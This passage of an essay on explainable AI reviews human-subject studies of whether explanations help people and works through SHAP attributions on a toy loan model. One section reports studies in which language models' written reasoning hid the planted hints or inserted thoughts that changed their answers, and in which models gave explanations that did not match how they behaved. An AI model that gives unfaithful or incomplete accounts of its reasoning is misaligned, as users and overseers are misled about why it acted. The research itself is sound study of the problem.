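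More trust isn't always a good result. If an auditor has found that many of the bank's guarantors never pay, an explanation of how the model treats guarantors ought to lower her trust in the model.

A short explanation can mislead people if it leaves out a factor that mattered. Suppose a borrower got a loan because of her income and her repayment record. If the explanation mentions only her income, she may stop worrying about her repayments and lose the loan when it comes up for renewal.

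To measure how useful an explanation is, researchers have to give people a task with known answers and compare how well they do with and without the explanation. A questionnaire is enough to measure plausibility, satisfaction and trust, and a word count is enough to measure length.

### Seeing the whole model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four preregistered experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a model to help them estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. One version of the model used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracting $260,000. The other used eight. Some participants saw the model's full formula, and others saw only the predicted price.

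Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two versions of the model gave the same or nearly the same price, so only the presentation of the model varied. The formula on the screen was the model itself, so it was perfectly faithful, and any failure to help people could not have come from unfaithfulness.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. For each of twelve apartments, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula.

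Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people made good use of the predictions. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by copying the model's price than by adjusting it. Those who saw the two-feature formula did not stay significantly closer to the model than those with the hidden eight-feature version. The researchers had planned for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. People who saw the short formula were more confident that the model was right, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In a second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, even that difference was no longer significant.

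Seeing the formula made people worse at catching a large mistake. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even when another one would be of no use. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the two-feature formula gives 3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too high. Everyone with a model overestimated the price, and those who could see the formula corrected the error less than those who could not. The second experiment gave the same result.

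Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, and seeing the formula no longer did any harm. In the fourth, some participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula again made people do worse if they hadn't read the warning, but the researchers found no significant difference among those who had. This fits the idea of distraction but doesn't prove it, because participants who read the warning didn't have to notice the unusual combination themselves.

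The results make sense given what each task requires. A person can predict the model's output using only the formula, but to catch its mistake she also has to know that few buyers of a one-bedroom apartment will pay for a third bathroom, and the formula contains no information about buyers. Similarly, knowing the loan model by heart isn't enough to detect that a guarantor's signature is forged.

The experiments covered one kind of model and one subject, and the participants were lay people paid a flat fee regardless of accuracy. Professional valuers might have noticed the third bathroom whatever else was on the screen.

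### Predicting what a model will do

Some researchers judge usefulness by one task, predicting the model's behaviour. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) treats an explanation as useful insofar as it lets an evaluator reproduce that behaviour on new inputs. It also warns that language models used in place of human readers can make these predictions without relying on the explanations, which is a good reason to run the test on people.

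Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, did so with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They collected 2,166 answers in 39 tests. One of their models judged whether an excerpt from a film review was positive, and the other judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME imitates the model near one input with a weighted sum and shows the weights.
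- Anchor gives a rule under which the model will very probably repeat its answer, which makes it a looser kind of sufficient reason.
- Prototype shows the stored example that the input most resembles.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that ends in a different answer, which makes it a counterfactual explanation.
- Composite combines the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The counterfactual test was like the one Mayne and colleagues later gave to language models, except that the second input was an edited version of the first. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of cases where the model was right and where it was wrong, so a student who always gave the true answer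 would have matched the model only half the time.

Before they saw any explanations, the students predicted the model's output correctly 62.7 percent of the time on film reviews and 70.7 percent on incomes. Only two gains were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on the income data, and Prototype raised it by 9.5 points in the counterfactual tests, each with a margin of error of almost 9 points. The other changes ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 7.4, and any of them could be due to chance.

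Even the two successes call for some caution, because Hase and Bansal report twenty such comparisons, and about one in twenty would pass the usual significance test by chance if no explanation had any effect. But they acknowledge that, with margins of error this wide, the study could easily have missed a real benefit of several points.

The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well the explanations showed why the system "thought what it did". On the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range on the income data was almost the same. These results don't show that higher-rated explanations helped more, but they don't rule out a weak link. On the income data, LIME had both the highest average rating, 5.36, and the largest gain. Composite had the second-highest rating, 5.10, but its gain was 0.3 points. A designer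 who relied on the ratings would have thought the two nearly equal.

One of the failures shows how an explanation can correctly answer the wrong query. The review model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's whole explanation was the word "bittersweet". The edited sentence replaced that word with "teary", among other changes, and the model classified it as negative. Anchor's rule covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it gave the students no information about the edited one. They had a counterfactual question about the edited sentence, but the explanation was closer to a sufficient reason for the original prediction. Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods will have to distinguish sufficient factors from necessary ones.

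### Test questions and real decisions

Outside an experiment, people want to make a good decision, and the model's advice is one of the things they consider. They rarely need to predict the model's output for its own sake. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked whether a prediction exercise, which they call a proxy task, shows which explanations will work better in real decisions.

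The experiments used 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75 percent of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the main ingredients it had recognized. In the proxy task, 183 people who already knew the true fat content predicted the AI's answer from its explanation. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations of both kinds, 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 had no help.

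| Measure | Four similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, proxy task (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Accuracy, proxy task | 64% | 64% |
| Trust in the AI, own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Accuracy of own decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy of own decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The proxy task failed to predict which explanations people would prefer when making their own decisions. In the proxy task, 62 percent of participants preferred the similar plates, but 63 percent of those who made their own decisions preferred the ingredient lists. The proxy task also didn't show that people would be far less likely to catch the AI's mistakes with one kind of explanation. Asking the decision-makers didn't reveal this either, because they preferred and trusted the version with which they caught fewer errors.

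Explanations helped overall. People were right 46 percent of the time with no AI, 68 percent with only the AI's recommendation, and 74 percent when it also came with an explanation. The recommendation therefore added 22 points and the explanation 6. With explanations, people did about as well as the AI would have done alone. The two comparison groups were small, but Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

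They think that attention explains the mismatch. People have to study the explanation to do the proxy task, but when they judge a meal they can glance at the recommendation and move on. A small follow-up supports this. Eleven people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention.

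The experiment used a simulated AI, so the explanations didn't come from a real model. It tested how people read two styles of explanation, but it cannot show which style would work better when an algorithm has to compute it from an actual model. Examples also don't always have the advantage. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a study of stock trading by Cau and colleagues in which people relied more on a confident but wrong AI when given examples than when given explanations based on features or rules.

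*Explanations are a Means to an End* offers a reason why results vary so much from task to task. It reanalyses two earlier controlled studies, one on judging whether a text was deceptive and one on judging whether its sentiment was positive or negative. The two tasks differed substantially in how much explanations could add to what people already managed without them. In the deception study, people without explanations did little better than somebody who knew only how common deception was, which left a lot to gain, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions.

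The loan officer and the trainee differed in the same way. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends testing some people without explanations first to find out what they lack, then choosing explanations that supply it. But two reanalysed studies are too few to show how often explanations improve decisions in general.

### How often researchers test usefulness

Experiments like these are uncommon. Moshkovitz and colleagues gathered 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, and had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. Based on the model's answers, 77 percent of the papers mainly proposed a new method, 56 percent claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful, and 11 percent claimed to include a study with human users.

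The figures record what papers claimed to do, not how well they did it. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 percent of them. An error rate of around 12 percent would make a figure of 11 percent unreliable, although it is probably easier to tell whether a paper has a user study than to answer most of the other questions. The share of papers with a user study was steady, at 9 to 11 percent for each of the six conference meetings the team covered. It was 19 to 20 percent in a smaller set of papers from one conference on computer vision and one on language processing. The team left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

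Other counts differ, partly because they cover different literature. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) bases the figure in its title on a search of Scopus, a large database. It also cites a survey of 300 papers from top AI conferences, which found that one in five evaluated their methods with users. By all of these counts, most researchers never show their explanations to users. Even the higher figures may overstate how often researchers test usefulness, since a user study can measure only whether people liked the explanations.

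Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations. Fifteen did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Fifteen said they had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility. Four had run a user study, and eight had not checked correctness at all, some of them because the explanations matched their expectations.

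Yet 26 of the 34 said that the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. With so little checking, this is better evidence that they were satisfied than that the methods were useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who had found explanations helpful may have been more willing to answer the survey. About 70 percent of the respondents worked at universities, so this survey of "practitioners" provides limited evidence about banks and hospitals.

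They propose measuring how well people perform a specific task instead of asking people whether they find an explanation plausible or satisfying. Because such studies are expensive, they would still allow automatic scores, but only if someone has first shown that the score predicts human performance on that task.

### Whether the reader may be an expert

Bordt and colleagues would object to letting ordinary users decide whether an explanation is any good. Students have to learn how to read a p-value, and this isn't considered a flaw in p-values. Feature attributions from SHAP are at least as complicated, so Bordt and colleagues expect these and many other explanations to be useful mainly to people trained in data science. They make an exception for counterfactual explanations, which they think anyone can read. They also think computed explanations only superficially resemble the reasons people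 give for their own behaviour, and see no cause to expect the same benefits from both.

This is a good objection to demanding that every explanation suit everybody. It is compatible with the definition of usefulness, which allows the reader to be a statistician, and it limits what follows from the apartment experiments, whose participants were lay people. But an explanation meant for experts still has to help experts do something, and a test with experts can establish whether it does. Hase and Bansal tested students who had some relevant training and had passed a check that they understood the method, and most of the explanations still produced no clear gain. The students were hardly experts, so the explanations might have helped experienced data scientists more, but they might also have failed to help, since practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations that they misunderstand.

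An explanation's usefulness also depends on the kind of expertise its users have. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* describes a study by Wang and Yin in which people predicted whether offenders would commit another crime. When users had some expertise in the subject of the decision, rather than in statistics, explanations that showed each feature's contribution met more of the researchers' goals, such as helping them understand the model and trust it to the right degree.

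Often an expert reads the explanation and somebody else needs the conclusion. For example, a bank's statistician might study a table of attributions and then tell a refused applicant to find a guarantor. The table has to be useful to the statistician, while the applicant only needs useful advice. If the bank sends the table directly to the applicant, she has to be able to use it without the statistician's training.

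Moshkovitz and colleagues also exempt research that studies the insides of models mainly to understand deep learning scientifically, and they direct their criticism at methods that claim to help users. In their survey, 31 percent of papers were mainly about concept-based explanations, which describe a model's behaviour in terms of concepts that people recognize, and 19 percent were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms, with some overlap between the two groups. Some of these papers presumably had purely scientific aims and needed no user study, so the figure of 11 percent may make the field look more negligent than it is.

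However, 76 percent of all the papers claimed to demonstrate a concrete practical benefit, such as debugging a model or finding a misleading correlation. Researchers can measure some of these benefits without a human reader, for instance by using an explanation to improve a model and then checking its accuracy. The scientific exemption no longer applies when the benefit depends on a person drawing the right conclusion. A researcher who wants to know how a network adds two numbers can publish the mechanism without testing whether it helps people. But if an engineer later uses that finding to decide whether a model is safe to release, somebody should test whether it helps her decide correctly.

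## Convincing explanations that are false of the model

If researchers can test directly whether an explanation helps an engineer decide correctly, it is fair to ask why anyone should also care whether it is true of the model. The usual answer is an argument in four steps:

1. Readers take an explanation as a report of what produced the output.
2. From this report they infer how the model will behave in cases they have not seen.
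3. They act on the inference.
4. A false explanation therefore causes errors that they would not have made with no explanation at all.

Suppose a woman with a high income, a bad repayment record and a guarantor, her brother, applies for a loan from the bank in our example. The model approves her because of the guarantor, but the bank tells her it was because of her high income. She infers that she would have got the loan without a guarantor. When the loan comes up for renewal, she releases her brother from his promise, and the model rejects her. If the bank had told her nothing, she would have had no reason to change anything.

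The claim is that a false explanation has negative usefulness for some readers and tasks, meaning that those readers do worse with it than with no explanation. Testing this requires a comparison, because people who make mistakes after reading a false explanation might have made the same mistakes without it. Sun names the harms people usually fear: unjustified confidence in a model's outputs, hidden failures, and mistaken beliefs about why the model made its decisions.

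### Explanations as reports

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online to work with an AI adviser called Marvin. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Everyone with an adviser saw its recommendation and how confident it was, and most also saw an explanation.

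Many of these explanations came from researchers and did not describe how the model had reached its recommendation. For the reviews, some participants saw words that LIME had identified as important to the model, and others saw a convincing phrase that a researcher had chosen. For the law questions, no automatic method gave reasonable explanations, so a researcher wrote a short argument for each answer. The researcher took the arguments for the correct answers from a preparation book and made up arguments in the same tone for the wrong ones.

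In a pilot study with explanations computed from the model, participants were confused when the explanations didn't seem to match what the model did. This suggests that they expected the explanations to report the model's behavior. In the main study, participants were about as accurate with the researcher's phrases as with LIME's, and they preferred the researcher's. Readers can evidently accept an explanation that has nothing to do with the model in place of one that does. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the researcher's phrases were also better chosen.

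The evidence for this step is indirect, because nobody asked the participants whether they took the explanations as reports about the model. Someone reading the law questions could instead have treated an explanation as an argument about the question and ignored where it came from. The objection that faithfulness is sometimes unnecessary starts from this possibility.

### What a reader would have predicted

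A case in the simulatability study by Mayne and colleagues shows how readers get from an explanation to a wrong prediction. A driverless car has lost its brakes. If it stays on course, it will hit a concrete barrier and kill the four people inside: two male doctors, a male executive and another man. If it swerves, it will kill four pedestrians crossing on a red signal: two female doctors, a female executive and another woman.

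GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course. It explained that both options would kill four people and that keeping the current trajectory is generally preferable to swerving into pedestrians. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice and appealed to a principle of "not taking active measures" to harm others. (Mayne and colleagues also attribute this phrase to GPT-5.2 in their summary, but in the transcripts it belongs to Claude.)

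The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that the women were in the car and the men on the crossing. A reader of either explanation would predict that the model would stay on course again, because the number of deaths, the professions, the red signal and the direction of the car were the same, and neither explanation gave any weight to sex. All five language models that served as predictors got it wrong. Both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 swerved, so in both versions they chose the option that killed the men.

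The models may really have been following a rule to spare women, but each model answered each version only once, and a model that doesn't consistently choose the same option can reverse its choice by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation because two models reversed in the same direction, but this doesn't rule it out. On another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily, and Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that they could not judge such an explanation without asking the question many times.

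The example also doesn't show whether readers would have predicted better without the explanation. A reader who saw only the first choice could explain it by a preference for staying on course, protecting pedestrians or sparing women. Only the last would lead them to predict the swerve, so they might well have been wrong too, though less confident. The study's rate of "highly misleading" explanations has the same limitation, because it doesn't account for whether the predictors were right before they read the explanation.

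Gemma 3 12B's negative score on the moral dilemmas means that predictors made about 30 percent more errors with its explanations than without them. So false explanations can be worse than no explanation, at least for readers that are language models. Human readers may be less likely to be misled, because they often infer very little from explanations. Most of the explanations that Hase and Bansal gave their students produced no clear change in how well the students predicted the model.

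Explanations can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned more than $50,000 a year. It attributed the prediction mainly to her occupation and did not mention her race or marital status. Yet it reversed the prediction for a woman who was Black and divorced but otherwise had the same profile.

This case is striking but atypical. For each feature, Mayne and colleagues divided the rate of highly misleading explanations when that feature changed by the rate when it did not. On the income data, the ratio was close to 1 for race, sex and age, so changing them did not make a misleading explanation more likely. Changes in education or occupation raised the rate by a quarter or more. The models mostly failed to explain how they used the features that were central to the task. This looks more like difficulty putting their reasoning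 into words than an attempt to hide a bias.

### Accepting advice, right or wrong

Bansal and colleagues measured what people did with the explanations. They chose review examples on which the AI was right 84 percent of the time, close to people's accuracy on their own. On the law questions, the AI was right 65 percent of the time and people 67 percent. The researchers also paid bonuses for accuracy, and on the reviews, anyone who always copied the AI would have missed the largest bonuses. Participants therefore had good reason to look for the AI's mistakes.

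Seeing the AI's recommendation and confidence raised people's accuracy on the beer reviews from 82 percent to 89 percent, above the AI's own 84 percent. When people also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, their accuracy was 88 percent, and Bansal and colleagues found no significant improvement from explanations on any of the three tasks.

This flat average combined two opposite effects. Explanations made people more likely to answer correctly when the AI was right but, on both the beer reviews and the law questions, more likely to answer incorrectly when it was wrong. In both cases, people followed the AI's advice more often. The book reviews were an exception, since explanations raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on it less after seeing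 a few obvious errors.

The researchers tried to counter this effect by also explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts a recommendation must still find the right answer without it.

These results support the claim that people act on explanations. They don't show that faithfulness would have protected anyone, because explanations computed from the model also made people more willing to accept its advice. Even an explanation containing only true statements can create unwarranted trust if whoever produced it left out the facts that would have worried the reader.

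### A cue that nobody suspects

People often recommend explanations for catching models that are right for the wrong reasons. A model that reads X-rays may learn to recognize a hospital's tag in the corner of the image instead of the disease, because the two went together in its training data. Such a tag is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022) asked whether an engineer who doesn't already suspect the cue would discover it from the explanations.

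They deliberately built defective models that relied on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For the tag, they pasted it onto every hand X-ray of a child before puberty and trained a network to estimate age from the altered images. To confirm that the network relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays that the network had assigned to other age groups and counted how often the network switched to "pre-puberty". They called a model defective if it switched in more than 85 percent of cases, and normal if it did so in fewer than 10 percent for every cue.

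When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the defective model's heat maps marked it. An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may only look at images without it, and the maps for those images cannot show it. Those maps may still be accurate, because the model has to rely on something else when an X-ray has no tag. Similarly, a faithful account of an approval without a guarantor doesn't show what effect a guarantor would have. To find an unsuspected cue, the engineer needs a query that covers many inputs, including some that contain the cue.

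Some of the maps were false. When Adebayo and colleagues gave normal models images with the tag, the heat maps tended to mark the tag even though these models ignored it. Trusting such a map would lead an engineer to reject a sound model. The blurred background caused the opposite problem, as none of the heat-map methods reliably showed that a model depended on it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw heat maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and some saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names. A control group saw only the predictions. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible spurious cues. The table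 gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the defective model. Among people who were warned, only those given TCAV clearly rejected it, and TCAV tests for a cue only if somebody has thought to name it. The explanations were still of some use, since people who saw them gave the defective model a median rating of 3, and people who saw none gave it 4. The heat maps and TCAV seem to have made people hesitate, but the training images lowered the rating of the normal model as much as that of the defective one.

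*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a less bleak view. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown cues and argues that some may be effective. Even so, heat maps that look reasonable are weak evidence that a model has no hidden defect, and they are not enough to justify releasing it.

### Hints that models use without mentioning

Researchers can estimate how often language models give false or incomplete explanations by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that biased prompts could change a model's answers while its written reasoning never mentioned the bias. In 2025 Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models, which write out their thinking at length before they answer, using cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". According to *Counterfactual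 Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning were often less likely to mention such cues, although they were more faithful by other measures.

Suppose a model picks D because of the professor but justifies D entirely from the subject matter. A reader will expect the model to pick D again without the professor, so leaving the professor out makes the explanation false as a report of why the model picked D.

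Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice exam questions with misleading hints, and collected 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. In 11.8 percent of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in neither its thinking nor its answer. Someone who read only the answer, as most users do, would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of these cases.

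The results depended heavily on the kind of hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models acknowledged it in both their thinking and their answer 58.8 percent of the time. When the hint was of a kind Young classes as unethical, they acknowledged it in their thinking but not in their answer 62.7 percent of the time. Models also differed in how often the thinking and the answer diverged, from 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash.

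These rates are less exact than they look. *Lie to Me* (2026) classified the same kind of data in two ways. The overall rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint was 69.7 percent when a language model judged it, and 82.6 percent with a method that relied partly on matching patterns in the text. For hints that appeal to the model's tendency to please, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. A passage can mention a professor without saying that the professor's opinion determined the answer, and the two methods may treat such passages differently. Some models might also have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

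*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) comes closer to establishing the cause, because the experimenters inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The answers changed accordingly. When the inserted reasoning was extreme, Qwen3-8B disclosed it in 1.0 percent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1 percent and Qwen3-235B in 17.9 percent. When it was more plausible, Qwen3-8B disclosed it in 14.2 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 35.3 percent. A model's reasoning doesn't normally contain sentences written by other people, so these figures may not apply to ordinary use. They do show that a thought in a model's reasoning can change its answer without being disclosed to the user.

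Mayne and colleagues object that tests with hints work only on models that fall for them, which newer models do less and less. A test that changes ordinary features of the input avoids this problem. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* does so with eight models that answer questions about pictures. An image editor removes one object, such as a backpack, and the researchers measure how far the model's answer probabilities move:

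shift = ½ × (sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all answers)

If removing an object changes the probabilities of three answers from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the shift is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4 + 0) = 0.4. A faithful explanation should tend to mention the object when the shift is large. The models' explanations did not do this reliably. Some left out an object whose removal changed the probabilities greatly, and others mentioned one whose removal made little difference. Explanations written after the answer followed the shifts more closely than reasoning written before it, which is surprising if you think of the earlier reasoning as the process that leads to the answer. In a manual check of 141 examples, the edit and its description were correct in 124.

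### When the reader can check the answer

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) deny that faithfulness matters much when people use an AI's advice to make a single decision. They argue that an explanation helps these people only to the extent that it lets them verify that the advice is correct.

Suppose an AI must determine whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit. It answers "yes" and draws a path. Finding a path may take a long search, but anyone can check a drawn one by following it. Fok and Weld compare the path to a certificate in complexity theory, which is evidence that makes the answer to a hard problem quick to check. It doesn't matter how the AI found the path. It could have guessed, and a made-up account of its search would do no harm as long as the path led to the exit.

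The benefit can be large even when the AI is poor. In an example by Fok and Weld, an AI sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10 percent of the time, but its explanations show perfectly whether it is right. Avery, who is right 80 percent of the time alone, accepts the AI's correct answers and works out the rest herself. Her expected accuracy is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

and that of Blake, who is right half the time alone, rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The calculation assumes that the AI is as likely to be right on images they find hard as on images they find easy.

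Fok and Weld support their theory with 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed people to check the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either one alone. In the other 24, explanations never clearly produced this result. In three of those 24, the person and the AI together did outperform either one alone, but they also did so when the person saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, after the studies' outcomes had been published. Their standard is also stricter than usefulness as defined here. They count the food study by Buçinca and colleagues as a failure because the person and the AI together were no more accurate than the AI alone, although people did better with explanations than without them.

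The objection refutes the claim that every explanation must be faithful. Someone who follows a path an AI has drawn through a maze doesn't take it as a report on the AI, and she infers nothing about other mazes. The argument for faithfulness assumes that people do both, so it doesn't apply to her. Calling the path evidence for an answer, rather than an explanation of a model, only changes the name of what she finds useful.

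She is protected because a wrong path visibly runs into a wall. An argument in words offers less protection, because it can look sound when it isn't. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, participants answering law questions could read an argument for the recommended answer and look for the flaw, yet they followed wrong advice more often with the argument than without it.

Checking can also be one-sided, because the maze may still have another way out if the drawn path hits a wall. Fok and Weld expect that if the question were which of three exits is nearest, drawing the path to only one would help little, because the reader would still have to find and measure the paths to the other two.

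Most decisions people want explained can't be checked the way a solution to a maze can. For example, no explanation of a loan model lets an officer verify today that a borrower will repay over the next five years. Fok and Weld agree that checking is rarely possible in practice. They limit their claim to single decisions, and accept that faithful explanations may help people find faults in a model or predict how well it will work elsewhere.

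### Which tasks need a faithful explanation

An explanation has to be faithful to the model when the reader's question is about the model. An applicant planning to reapply needs to know what the model will do with the new application. A customer contesting a refusal needs the actual grounds for it, and an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know whether ethnicity affected the output. An engineer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it relies on. Unlike the maze solver, none of them can test the explanation by looking at the world, so a false one will go unnoticed unless somebody tests it against the model.

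An explanation need not be faithful to the model when the reader's question is about the world, she can check the answer with less effort than it would take to find it, and she does check it. Examples are a path through a maze, a quotation from a trusted source that settles a question of fact, and a hypothesis that a scientist takes from an explanation and tests in the laboratory.

Many decisions fall outside both groups. A loan officer deciding on one applicant wants to know whether that person will repay, which is a question about the world, but he cannot check the answer. A faithful explanation may not improve his decision, and a convincing false one may lead him to accept bad advice. If the bank can't give him a faithful explanation, it would do better to show him only the recommendation and a reliable measure of confidence. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, this helped people as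 much as explanations did.

An explanation can change groups when its reader's purpose changes. If the person with the maze starts using the drawn paths to guess which kinds of maze the AI can solve, she is asking about the model, and an invented story about how it searches can now mislead her.

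## Accurate explanations that readers misread

True explanations can mislead people who have a question about the model, just as false ones do. The loan applicant mistook a correct answer for the answer to a different question, and concluded that the bank never lends to people with a bad record.

Feature attributions are easy to misread. A reader sees a short list of inputs, each with a positive or negative number, and it seems to need no explanation. SHAP defines these numbers exactly, but few readers would guess the definition.

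### How Shapley values divide up a decision

Game theorists use Shapley values to divide the proceeds of a joint project fairly among the people who contributed to it. SHAP treats a model's inputs as the contributors and its output as the proceeds.

Suppose all eight possible loan applicants are equally common. The model approves five of them, so without knowing anything about an applicant, the chance of approval is 5/8. The model outputs 1 for our applicant, who has a high income, a clean record and no guarantor. The Shapley values divide the difference, 3/8, among her three inputs.

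To find them, we reveal her inputs one at a time and note how far each one moves the chance of approval. If we reveal her income first, the chance rises from 5/8 to 3/4, because the model approves three of the four applicants with a high income. Her clean record then raises it to 1, and the missing guarantor leaves it there. But each input's effect depends on the order. If we reveal the missing guarantor first, the chance drops from 5/8 to 1/4. Shapley values therefore average each input's effect over every possible order.

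| Order of revealing | High income | Clean record | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, G | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| I, G, D | 1/8 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| D, I, G | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| D, G, I | 1/2 | 1/8 | −1/4 |
| G, I, D | 1/4 | 1/2 | −3/8 |
| G, D, I | 1/2 | 1/4 | −3/8 |
| Average | 7/24 | 7/24 | −5/24 |

For a model with d inputs, Bordt and colleagues give the general formula, which in slightly different notation is:

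φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × ( E[f | x_S and xᵢ] − E[f | x_S] )

Here S runs over every set of inputs that doesn't contain input i. E[f | x_S] is the model's average output among applicants who have the same values as our applicant for the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before input i.

### What the applicant may conclude

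The three values are correct, and they add up to 3/8. Suppose the bank sends them to the applicant as its explanation.

Losing her high income would reverse the decision, but she may conclude that it would lower her chance by 7/24, or about 29 percentage points, and that she would still be likely to get the loan. She may also conclude that the missing guarantor counts against her and look for one. A guarantor would change nothing, because the model already approves her.

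The value −5/24 means that learning she has no guarantor lowers the expected approval rate by 5/24, averaged over the orders in which somebody could learn her inputs. This compares her with the whole population, half of whom have guarantors. She wanted to know what would happen to her own application if one input changed, but the average mixes that case with several others.

If she finds a guarantor anyway, the value for her high income falls to 1/12 by the same calculation. The value is still positive, even though she could now lose that income and keep the loan.

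A positive value doesn't even show that the model uses the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that one version of SHAP can give large attributions to irrelevant features. Suppose the application form also asks whether the applicant owns a car, the model ignores the answer, and everyone with a high income owns a car while nobody else does. Learning that she owns a car then raises her expected chance of approval as much as learning her income does, so the formula above gives car ownership and income 11/96 each. Other versions of SHAP break the link between car ownership and income, and they give car ownership 0. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses ethnicity has to find out which version produced the numbers.

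### Two models with the same attribution

These problems occur in a tiny model with yes-or-no inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a similar problem affects a large family of attribution methods when applied to models as flexible as neural networks.

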